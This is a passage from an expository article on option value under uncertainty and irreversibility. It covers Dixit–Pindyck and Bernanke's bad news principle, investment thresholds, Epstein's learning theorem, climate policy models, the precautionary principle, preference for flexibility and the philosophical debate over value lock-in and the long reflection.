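The Dixit–Pindyck value can also be larger than QOV. Suppose the factory costs 2,300 today and will cost 1,600 next year. Building now has an NPV of −100, so a now-or-never choice is worth nothing and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the full 773. QOV is still 227, and the other 545 comes from the fall in cost, which the firm already knew about. The *Finance Framework* paper argues that such cases refute Hanemann's result that QOV is never smaller than the value of information. But a firm without information could also wait for the lower cost, so the information is worth only 227, which equals QOV and is consistent with Hanemann's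 result.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* recommends that analysts drop QOV because it can't settle a decision without SOV, and the sum of the two is just the value of a call option that the holder can exercise next year. QOV also leaves out the income available now, whether from widgets or the dam's electricity. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the more convenient rule, because a positive value always means that the investor should wait. QOV and SOV are more useful for explaining the decision, since they separate what the firm gains by learning from what it could get by postponing alone. The two approaches always lead to the same decision when used correctly.

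### The bad news principle

As with the dam, only the possibility of bad news gives the firm a reason to wait. Ben Bernanke turned this into a rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980): an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the factory, the cost of delay is 55. The chance of a mistake is one half and its size is 500 next year, or 455 discounted to today, so the expected loss is 227 and the firm should wait.

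Changing the two possible prices separately shows that the better one has no effect on the comparison.

| Possible prices next year | Value of building now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| 500 or 100 | 1,600 | 1,773 | 173 |
| 300 or 50 | 350 | 773 | 423 |
| 300 or 140 | 800 | 773 | −27 |

Raising the good price to 500 adds 1,000 to the value of both plans, because the firm will own the factory if the price rises, whether it builds now or waits. Lowering the bad price hurts the firm only if it has already built. The table also supports Bernanke's remark that the size of a positive NPV is a poor guide to timing, since the firm should postpone a project with an NPV of 1,600 but go ahead with one whose NPV is 800.

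Bernanke called this the bad news principle in the 1983 published version of the paper. It applies only to the choice between investing now and waiting. Good news still matters when a firm decides whether a project is worth doing at all, or how much to pay for the opportunity.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extends the principle to projects whose profits can rise or fall by a step in every period. The investor compares entering now with waiting until profits first reach the next step up. Income from that moment on is the same under both plans, so the investor should enter now if what the project earns in the meantime exceeds the reduction in the present value of the entry cost from waiting. A price ceiling or top rate of tax that applies only to profits above the level at which firms would enter anyway therefore makes the project less valuable but does not change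 when they invest.

Bernanke wanted to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. Suppose a country imports its energy, and foreign producers have just formed a cartel that may or may not last. Firms can buy machines that save energy or machines that use a lot of it. The first kind will be a mistake if the cartel collapses, and the second if it survives. Many firms will therefore buy neither for now, even though either looks more profitable than leaving the money idle. Investment drops, even if no firm is averse to risk, and then recovers as it becomes clear whether the cartel will last.

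### The investment threshold

In the factory example, all the news arrives after one year. But most prices keep changing, so an investor who waits for the uncertainty to end will wait forever. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, final version published in 1986), McDonald and Siegel worked out when such an investor should stop waiting. One of their examples is a government that can build a canal through the Florida Everglades at any time but can't repair the damage afterwards.

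Let V be the present value of the project's income if the investor goes ahead today, and let I be the cost. V follows a random walk with drift:

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

The first term is a steady trend, in which V grows at an average rate of α a year. The second consists of random shocks dz, which average zero. Their size depends on the volatility σ, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. The opportunity to invest never expires, and the investor always knows the project's current value but not its future value.

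Since the future looks the same from any date, the best plan is to choose a threshold C and invest when V first reaches it. A higher threshold brings a larger gain, C − I, but the investor will receive it later, or perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel show that the average discount factor on the gain is (V/C)^b, where b is a number greater than 1 that depends on the interest rate, the trend and the volatility. The opportunity is therefore worth

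(C − I) × (V/C)^b.

The threshold that makes this as large as possible is

V* = [b/(b − 1)] I.

In Pindyck's version of the model, the formula for b is

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the payout rate, the yearly income the investor loses by waiting, as a share of V. If the investor is indifferent to risk, δ equals r − α.

Suppose r and δ are both 4% and the volatility is 20%, which was about the volatility of the American stock market when McDonald and Siegel wrote. Then σ² is 0.04, (r − δ)/σ² is 0 and 2r/σ² is 2. This gives b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so V* = 2I, which means the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

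If a project costs 100 and is currently worth 100, its NPV is zero. With a threshold of 200, the gain is 100 and the average discount factor is (100/200)² = 1/4, so the opportunity is worth 25. A threshold of 150 gives a gain of 50 and a discount factor of 4/9, and a threshold of 300 gives a gain of 200 and a discount factor of 1/9. With either, the opportunity is worth about 22. An investor who follows the best rule will often never invest. V has no upward trend in this case, so for an investor indifferent to risk it has only an even chance of ever reaching 200.

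The next table gives V* as a multiple of the cost for other volatilities and payout rates, with the interest rate still at 4%.

| Volatility | Payout rate 2% | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.43 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 4.84 | 2.76 | 1.78 |

Volatility raises the threshold because it makes bad news worse, and someone who has already invested can't undo the investment. It also makes the opportunity more valuable, since an investor who waits can still benefit from good news. At a payout rate of 4%, increasing volatility from 20% to 30% raises the value of the opportunity in the example from 25 to 36. Pindyck thinks this explains the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for land that might contain oil, but spent less on developing it.

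Income lost by waiting lowers the threshold. In Pindyck's example of a block of flats, an investor who holds only an option to buy loses more when more of the owner's return comes from rent and less from a rising price. As the payout rate becomes very large, the threshold falls towards I and the ordinary NPV rule applies again. If the payout rate were zero, the investor would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however valuable the project became. McDonald and Siegel found that it can be right to wait until a project is worth 20% more than it costs, even if its value falls by an average of 25% a year.

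The effect of interest rates depends on what else changes. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed. If it stays at 4% while r rises from 4% to 8%, the threshold goes up from 2 to 2.78 times the cost, because postponing the payment saves more. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the growth of V fixed, so the payout rate also rises to 8% and the threshold falls to 1.64. They treat the risk that V suddenly drops to zero, for instance because a competitor brings out a better product, in a similar way, by adding its yearly probability to the discount rate. A 4% yearly probability again lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.64.

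### Limits of the method

The trader's calculation for the factory works because widgets have a market. More generally, the calculation requires a traded asset, or combination of assets, that rises and falls with the value of the project. Pindyck expects this to hold for most commodities but perhaps not for a new product unlike any existing one, and nobody trades anything that tracks the value of a wild canyon. The investor can still use the threshold formula in such cases by choosing a discount rate, but theory can't determine the correct rate without strong assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

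Volatility is harder to estimate. An oil company can use decades of prices, but a one-off decision has no such record, so analysts run simulations or borrow a figure from the shares of companies in a similar business. With the payout and interest rates both at 4%, a project worth twice its cost should start now if volatility is 10% but should be delayed if it is 30%, so an analyst who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth can't use the formula to decide.

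It is also easy to put the wrong kind of uncertainty into the formula, because volatility measures how fast news arrives, which may have little to do with how much the investor doesn't know. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on timing if it is unlikely to shrink soon. In one of his models, an investor's estimate of the chance of success is the share of white marbles in an urn, and each new observation adds a marble, white for success and black for failure. One more success raises the estimate from 50% to 60% if two of four marbles are white, but barely changes it if 200 of 400 are. Both investors think the odds are even, but the first has much more to gain by waiting for another observation. The two-period model is usually a better description than a random walk for a decision like the one at the canyon, where a single study may settle the main question.

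The effect of volatility is also less certain when investors dislike risk. If a project's value tends to move with the stock market, more volatility raises the return that investors demand. McDonald and Siegel show that this can outweigh the usual effect, so that investors have less reason to wait when a project is more volatile.

Another objection is that all these calculations assume the investor will walk away after bad news. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), the business strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal doubted that firms can be relied on to do so. The holder of a share option can't influence the share price, and on the expiry date anyone can see whether the option is worth exercising. But a firm that has paid for a prototype can redesign it or look for different customers, so its managers can always say that the project hasn't succeeded yet and may never have to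 admit that it has failed. Adner and Levinthal concluded that the theory applies best when a firm can state in advance what would make it stop. However, a firm that follows such a rule may abandon a project that was about to prove useful for something nobody had planned.

In the factory example, waiting is worth 773 if the managers would build next year only after a price rise. If they would build whatever the price, waiting is worth 545, less than the 600 from building today, so they should build now. Each percentage point of chance that they would build after a price fall lowers the value of waiting by about 2.3, so building today is worth more than waiting if that chance is above 76%.

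## When the prospect of learning does not justify more caution

In the canyon and factory examples, one option is final and the other leaves the choice open, so the prospect of learning can only favour waiting. The irreversibility effect is the broader claim that people who expect better information should keep more flexibility in any decision. But many decisions are about how much to do, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit this decade. Today's choice may also affect both which options people have later and how well off they are. In these cases, the prospect of learning is sometimes a reason to be less cautious.

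### What counts as better information

To test the claim, economists rank sources of information using a definition that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One source is more informative than another if everyone would do at least as well with it, whatever decision they face. For example, Hosiasson's photographer is better off with a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time than with one right 55% of the time. Someone with the better forecast can turn it into the worse one by reversing it at random five times in twelve, so they can do anything the worse forecast allows.

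Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, works with an equivalent definition based on beliefs. If sun and rain are equally likely, the better forecast leaves the photographer 80% or 20% confident of sun, and the worse one leaves them 55% or 45% confident. Both pairs average 50%, but the better forecast spreads the photographer's beliefs more widely. In symbols, let ξ be the list of probabilities that a person holds after a finding. Source Y is more informative than source Y′ if

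E[ρ(ξ)] under Y ≥ E[ρ(ξ)] under Y′, for every convex function ρ.

Some sources of information can't be ranked in this way. Suppose a chemical may be harmless, mildly toxic or deadly. One study will reveal only whether it is deadly, and another only whether it is harmless. Neither study is more informative, because some decisions depend on the first fact and some on the second.

### Why all-or-nothing choices are safe

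Epstein proved that the irreversibility effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice. The proof extends the earlier canyon result, which compared learning with not learning, to any improvement in a study. A better study never lowers the value of leaving the canyon wild and does not change the value of developing it today, so a planner who would wait for a poor study would also wait for a good one.

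This proof works for any attitude to risk and any way the first choice affects later benefits. Like the earlier result, it assumes that learning does not depend on development. It also assumes that leaving the canyon wild keeps every later option open.

### Epstein's condition

When a choice comes in degrees, Epstein's method is to ask how the benefit of doing slightly more today depends on what the planner will believe later. Let x be today's choice and y the later one, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, with probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on after the planner has learned something. The value of choosing x today and then making the best later choice is

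J(x, ξ) = max_y Σ_i ξ_i U(x, y, z_i),

where y can be any option that x has left open, and U is the total benefit over both periods. Let J_x be the slope of J, the gain from a small increase in x. Epstein's theorem has three parts:

- If J_x is concave in ξ, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If J_x is convex in ξ, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.
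- If J_x is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

The proof resembles the one showing that QOV is never negative. At the best x, the average of J_x over the possible findings is zero, since otherwise the planner could gain by raising or lowering x slightly. Better information spreads out the planner's beliefs, which raises the average of a convex function. If J_x is convex, its average rises above zero, so the planner should increase x.

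Epstein applied the theorem to a planner who can pave over farmland to build highways but can't turn highways back into farmland. If the planner later wants to pave more, keeping one more acre today has no later benefit, because the planner will pave it anyway. If the planner later wishes there were more farmland, the extra acre is worth its expected benefit in that period. The later gain from keeping the acre is therefore the larger of zero and a quantity that is linear in the planner's beliefs. This makes the gain convex in those beliefs, so a planner who expects better information keeps more farmland. The same reasoning explains why, in the earlier example of the 100-hectare forest, the planner who would learn cleared 40 hectares instead of 50.

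In both cases, the first decision affects the second period only by limiting what the planner can do. Second-period benefits depend on how much land is farmed or forested then, not on when the rest was cleared. Pollution that builds up is different because today's emissions do harm later even if people never regret the options they gave up.

### A pollutant that accumulates

An invented example shows the difference this makes. A planner chooses emissions e₁ today and e₂ later. Emitting e in either period brings a benefit of e − e²/2, so the planner would emit 1 each time if there were no damage. Total emissions cause damage of θ(e₁ + e₂)²/2. The pollutant is equally likely to be harmless (θ = 0) or harmful (θ = 4), and there is no discounting.

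| The planner | Emissions today | Later, if harmless | Later, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| will learn nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| will learn θ, and can remove pollution later | 0.43 | 1 | −0.14 |
| will learn θ, but can't remove pollution | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |

Irreversibility makes the planner more careful. If the planner can't remove pollution later (emissions can't be negative), today's emissions fall from 0.43 to 0.33. But even with this constraint, a planner who expects to learn emits more today than one who doesn't.

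A planner who learns can adjust later emissions. Suppose the planner emits 0.20 today, so the last unit emitted brings a benefit of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Without learning, total emissions will be 0.40 and the average θ is 2, so the expected damage from one more unit is also 0.80, and the planner has no reason to change. With learning, the planner will cut later emissions to 0.04 if the pollutant is harmful, which is the only case in which emissions do damage. Total emissions in that case are only 0.24, so the expected damage from one more unit today is 0.5 × 4 × 0.24 = 0.48. This is less than the benefit of 0.80, so the planner should emit more today.

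Learning still raises the expected value of the best plan from 0.20 to about 0.42, even when the planner can't remove pollution. A planner who expected to learn but kept emissions at 0.20 as a precaution would get about 0.39. All three planners in the table emit much less than the 1 they would choose if they ignored the damage. The possibility of harm justifies caution in this example, but the prospect of learning about it does not justify more.

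Epstein's condition gives the same answer. Let m be the value of θ that the planner expects after learning. If the planner can remove pollution later, the slope of J is

1 − e₁ − (1 + e₁) × m/(1 + m).

The slope of J falls more and more slowly as m rises, so it is convex in m and learning raises emissions. If the planner can't remove pollution, the formula changes when m is above 1/e₁, where the planner would like to remove some. The slope is then 1 − e₁ − me₁, which falls faster as m rises. Because the slope is convex below 1/e₁ but bends the other way at that point, the general theorem no longer gives an answer for every kind of information.

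With different numbers, irreversibility can make the prospect of learning a reason to emit less today. Suppose θ is 4 with 90% probability and 24 with 10% probability. A planner who will learn nothing emits 0.077 today. One who will learn θ emits 0.101 if removal is possible, but only 0.068 if it is not. The pollutant is harmful at either value of θ, so good news would not lead to a large increase in later emissions, and the planner has a small chance of discovering that even today's emissions were far too high. The prospect of learning justifies more caution when the main thing the planner might discover is a disaster that later cuts can't repair.

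### Learning in climate models

By the 1990s, several economists were citing Arrow, Fisher and Henry to argue that the prospect of better climate science justified larger cuts in greenhouse gases now. But *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so governments can't use his theorem to decide whether the prospect of learning justifies larger cuts. The paper also identified a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect does hold.

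In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model of warming. They found that, for most parameter values, a government that expects better information about the damage should cut emissions less today than a government that expects none. The result compares two governments that both face uncertain damage, so it doesn't imply that today's cuts should be small. Economists also had much less evidence about the costs of warming at the time, and the second pollution example suggests that the result could change if a model gave more weight to rare but very severe damage.

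### Prudence and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with uncertain risks. Under a well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international environmental agreement, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examined when economic theory supports such a rule. They compared two societies that face the same risk, one that expects scientific progress and one that expects none, and asked when the first should do more to prevent harm today.

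In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ now and c₂ later, and a share δ of what they consumed earlier remains harmful. Each harmful unit does damage x, so their well-being in the second period is

v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)),

where v is a utility function. Scientists will learn something about x before people choose c₂.

The answer depends on two features of v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a small risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much they save in response to a risk to their future income. If people can undo their earlier exposure, learning leads them to consume less of the good today only if

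P > 2A.

Gollier and colleagues suggest that the condition reflects two opposing effects. Better information lets society consume more on average in the future, because it can adjust to what it learns. People therefore worry less about the future and consume more now, and this effect is stronger when A is larger. But society will also take on more of the risk after good news, which makes its future less predictable. Prudent people prepare for this by consuming less now. The condition gives the level of prudence above which the second effect outweighs the first.

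Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that people's attitude to losing, say, 10% of their consumption is the same however rich they are. A single number γ measures this aversion, and at a consumption level of c,

A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c.

P is greater than 2A only if γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be less than 1. The prospect of learning is a reason for more early prevention if γ is 0.5, and for less if γ is 2. If γ is 1, which makes the utility function logarithmic, learning makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues note that many climate models of the time used this function, which might explain why learning hardly mattered in them.

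The evidence does not settle whether people's γ is above or below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say that γ would have to be around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. For utility functions outside a standard family that includes this one, whether better information calls for more care also depends on the type of risk. The condition still applies if the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. Otherwise, better information calls for more care under some risks and less under others.

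Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by assuming that people can't remove toxic material faster than it decays. When P is at least 2A, irreversibility strengthens the case for early prevention. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, the scientists' message is worthless if it is right 50% of the time. When its reliability rises to 70%, the best level of consumption today falls from 10 to 4 if people can undo their exposure, and to less than 2 if they can't. With γ at 1, only irreversibility gives people a reason to consume less. With γ at 2, irreversibility still favors consuming less, but the prospect of learning favors consuming more. A slight improvement in reliability then lowers consumption when the message is right about 57% of the time, but raises it when the message is right about 67% of the time.

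A condition that depends on the third derivative of a utility function is of little use to a regulator, but it does show that irreversibility alone can't determine whether the prospect of scientific progress justifies early action. The answer also depends on people's preferences and the risk they face. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, add that even efficient precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, or when many countries share a pollution problem.

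### The case that the effect holds more widely

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists had become too pessimistic about the effect. One of their objections is that Epstein's theorem gives only a sufficient condition for learning to push a choice in a given direction, so a planner may have reason to be more careful even when the condition fails. They therefore object to calling Gollier and colleagues' conditions necessary. The disagreement is partly about what "necessary" means. Gollier and colleagues wanted conditions that would guarantee the effect for every study and, in their most general result, for every risk. Narain and colleagues point out that the effect can hold in a particular case without such a guarantee, as it does over part of the range in the example with γ at 2.

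Narain and colleagues' second objection is about the meaning of flexibility. In Epstein's example, a firm orders machines now and hires workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product but can no longer change the number of machines. Better information can raise or lower the order, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. This looks like a failure of the irreversibility effect if a small order is always the flexible choice, but Narain and colleagues argue that it isn't. They measure flexibility by the range of output that the firm can produce by hiring more or fewer workers. That range is widest with few machines if workers can easily replace them, and with many machines if they can't. In both cases, better information moves the order towards the more flexible choice.

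They therefore proposed a new test. Let x̂ be the choice that leaves the most flexibility, x* the best choice with better information, and x** the best choice with worse information. The irreversibility effect holds if

|x* − x̂| ≤ |x** − x̂|.

This test is more general than asking whether x* is smaller than x**, and the firm's output is a sensible thing to measure. But the test depends on how the analyst defines flexibility, and an analyst who can choose the definition after solving the problem can often find one that makes the effect hold.

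Narain and colleagues accepted two exceptions, which they considered unusual. One is a numerical example that Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1984, in which benefits rise and fall in a wave. The other is Epstein's savings problem, in which a person divides their wealth between three periods and finds out before the second what return their remaining savings will earn. Saving is the flexible choice, because money already spent can't be invested later. Yet people with a relative risk aversion above 1 save less if they expect to learn the return.

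Learning can have a very small effect on saving. Suppose someone divides 100 across three periods, and savings earn nothing between the first two periods, then either quadruple or keep their value with even odds. With no discounting and a relative risk aversion of 2, learning lowers first-period saving from 64.2 to 63.9. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, it raises first-period saving from 76.5 to 76.9.

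In standard utility functions, one number measures both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. Narain and colleagues ran simulations that separated the two. Learning reduced saving only when people disliked uneven consumption strongly enough, whatever their attitude to risk. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, the published version of their work, likewise says that the effect fails when people are unwilling to move consumption between periods. This suggests that a condition stated in terms of risk aversion, like that of Gollier and colleagues, may partly reflect dislike of uneven consumption.

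The pollution example is harder to dismiss as a special case, because its benefits and damages are ordinary smooth curves that the planner adds up over the two periods. If flexibility means the range of total pollution that the planner can still choose later, the most flexible choice today is to emit nothing. The prospect of learning raises today's emissions from 0.20 to 0.33, which reduces flexibility, so the irreversibility effect fails the new test as well as the old one.

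### When both choices are irreversible

Early pollution cuts can also commit money that nobody can recover, as Ha-Duong noted of climate policy, although the discussion so far has treated cuts as reversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies how the prospect of learning then gives the planner a reason to lower emissions but also a reason to spend less on pollution control.

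Suppose that warming is equally likely to prove severe or mild, and that the government will find out which next period. Equipment to cut emissions costs 40 now or, in today's money, 36 next period, and has no resale value. If warming proves severe, emissions during a one-period delay will cause permanent damage of 30, and never buying the equipment would cause a further 100. If warming proves mild, emissions do no harm.

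If the government will learn nothing, it should buy the equipment now for 40, because buying next period would cost 36 plus an expected 15 in damage, and never buying would cost an expected 65. If it will learn whether warming is severe, it should wait and buy only if it is, which lowers the expected cost to 0.5 × (36 + 30) = 33. The reasoning for preserving the canyon now supports delaying the environmental measure, because buying the equipment is the step that rules out a later choice.

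The government should instead buy now, even though it expects to learn, if emissions during the delay would cause damage of more than 44 in the severe case. It should also buy now if it could sell the equipment next period for what new equipment costs then, because resale would reduce the expected cost of buying now to 22.

Estimates differ on whether the irreversible accumulation of greenhouse gases matters more than irreversible spending on emissions control. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) used a numerical model of the economy and the climate, and found no significant effect from the accumulation of gases and a small one from sunk spending on control. Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999) found that the accumulation of gases had the stronger effect on how much to emit. Part of the difference comes from what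 each model treats as irreversible. In Kolstad's model, the irreversibility is that emissions can't be negative, which matters only if people would want to remove gas from the air. Narain and Fisher assume that some of the gas never decays, citing estimates that 13 to 18% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for several thousand years.

The two results also concern different questions. The uncertainty in Narain and Fisher's model is about whether a catastrophe will happen, and nobody can do anything useful afterward. People therefore cannot act on new information, so the finding is evidence about the cost of lasting pollution, not the value of learning. Saphores and Carr found that when uncertainty about the environment is small, neither irreversibility clearly outweighs the other, but when that uncertainty is large enough, a government should cut emissions immediately.

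### Precautions that carry risks

The same conflict arises for precautionary rules in general. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) criticizes a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. For example, the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature said that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harm. Sunstein does not object to weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration.

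Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A government that requires many years of tests before approving a drug protects patients from unsafe medicines, but some people die who would have survived with earlier access. Delaying the development of advanced AI could do similar harm. A country that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

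Expensive regulation can also harm people by making them poorer. In 2001 the United States was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost more than $200 million a year. The limit might save over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. On one low estimate, every $7 million of regulatory costs leads to one death because people have less to spend on staying healthy. At that rate, the limit could cause almost 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse the estimate, and other researchers put the figure at $15 million or $50 million per death. But anyone following a rule that demands protection against every plausible risk would have to take the $7 million estimate seriously.

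One defence of the strong version is that officials tend to neglect environmental harm, especially harm that will appear only after they leave office, so a rule biased towards caution might correct the error. Sunstein accepts that this can work in some settings. But either allowing or restricting a technology can harm the environment, as with nuclear power, and officials may just as easily overlook the people who would benefit from a new technology.

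Option theory offers a more workable rule because it requires the regulator to compare the losses from acting now with the losses from waiting. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information arrives. The rule depends on how well the regulator estimates the premium. Keeping a canyon wild for another year means giving up electricity that other power stations can supply, whereas keeping an effective drug off the market for a year causes deaths that later information cannot reverse.

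A regulator can sometimes act now and still keep the choice open. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one for this reason. A temporary tax reduces emissions while scientists study the damage, and firms that expect it to end have less reason to invest in costly equipment they might not need.

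## Keeping options open when the uncertainty is about values

The planners in the examples so far know what they want and are waiting for facts. Ecologists can report which species live in a canyon, but they can't establish how much a species matters compared with cheap electricity, and people's views on such questions change. Someone who expects their view to change can have a reason to keep options open even if they know all the facts.

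### Choosing a menu before knowing your tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose a diner is booking a table for Friday at one of three restaurants, where the first serves only fish, the second only steak, and the third both. A diner who knew which dish they would want would lose nothing by booking the restaurant that serves only that dish, yet many people would prefer the third.

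Kreps showed that this preference makes sense for people who are unsure of their future tastes. The theorem has two main conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding some dishes to a menu is worth nothing, adding them must still be worth nothing once the menu has grown in other ways. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if the value of a menu A were

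V(A) = Σ_s max_{x in A} U(x, s).

Here s is a possible future taste, and U(x, s) is the value of dish x to someone with that taste, weighted by the taste's probability. The next table gives invented, unweighted values for a diner equally likely to want fish or steak.

| Menu | Value if in the mood for fish | Value if in the mood for steak | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
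| Steak only | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The full menu is worth 2 more than the better of the two shorter menus. This difference is E[max] − max E, which is also the formula for QOV, except that here the uncertainty is about tastes rather than facts. It can't be negative, for the same reason that QOV can't.

Choices between menus reveal only the value of each option in a given mood multiplied by the probability of that mood. A 50% chance of a mood in which fish is worth 2 and steak 6 has the same effect on those choices as a 10% chance of a mood in which fish is worth 10 and steak 30. The same problem arises for someone who gives a small probability to a moral theory on which the stakes are very high. The value of keeping options open for that theory's sake depends on how its stakes compare with those of rival theories, and no observation can settle that comparison.

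Later work relaxed some of Kreps's assumptions. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini allow people to sometimes prefer commitment, like a dieter who chooses a restaurant without desserts. Ahn and Sarver compare the tastes implied by someone's choice of menu with those that appear in their later choices. Someone who would pay nothing for a wider menu, but then orders different dishes on different nights, has overlooked some of their tastes.

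The inequality E[max] ≥ max E assumes that whoever chooses later will pick what the person deciding now would consider best. Under that assumption, a wider menu can't do harm. But if a dieter booking a table expects to order a dessert that they now think they shouldn't eat, the longer menu is worse.

### Value lock-in and the long reflection

Several philosophers apply the case for flexibility to humanity as a whole. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued that people do not yet know in any detail which future would be best, so they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. William MacAskill argues similarly in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because some people couldn't live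 well without it, and MacAskill thinks people today probably make mistakes as bad. He concludes that they should put a lot of weight on "moral option value".

These philosophers want to postpone value lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it as an event that greatly narrows the range of values that powerful people or institutions might ever adopt. Until now, rulers have died and their successors have wanted different things, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence could preserve a set of values for millions of years or more. In one method described in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a dominant government trains an AI system to enforce a constitution, stores copies in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted.

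Unlike a flooded valley, such a lock-in has no physical obstacle to reversal. It is irreversible in practice because the people in charge never want to change course, perhaps having designed their successors to agree with them.

MacAskill's alternative is a long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and then put off settling the stars while perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which MichaelA also quotes, suggests the reflection could last centuries or more and compares it to the Renaissance, since ordinary life would continue. Ord thinks people could act before they finished reflecting, as long as they had enough confidence in the general direction before each step that might be irreversible.

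A delay of 10,000 years loses little if the future is long enough. MacAskill puts the Earth's remaining habitable time at 500 million to a billion years, and 10,000 years is at most 0.002% of that. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe during the delay matters much more. If that risk is one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 years is about 63%. To keep the total below 1%, the yearly risk must be no more than about one in a million. This is why MacAskill and Ord put safety first, though people now alive who hope to benefit from superintelligence would lose far more from such a delay.

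Keeping the peace for that long might itself require a lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's proposals would need a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and to limit competition between values. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) includes a hypothetical example in which a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable. If extinction is worth 0 and survival without the government is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Someone who always minimised the risk of catastrophe would accept the government despite its lower expected value.

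Ord sees a similar difficulty in the principle of preserving options, because some options, most clearly deliberate extinction, destroy others. Ord suggests delaying people's ability to choose extinction, or requiring a large supermajority, so that a society is unlikely to end itself by accident but could still do so if it became convinced this was best.

Temporary agreements are a more modest way to keep options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought them into force four years after that. The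 temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

### The option-value argument about extinction

The option-value argument gives a reason to prevent extinction even to people who doubt that humanity's future will be good overall, for example because they expect it to contain a great deal of suffering. If humanity survives, later generations will know more and can still choose extinction, whereas nobody can reverse it once it happens. The argument has the same form as the case against damming a canyon, with extinction in place of the dam.

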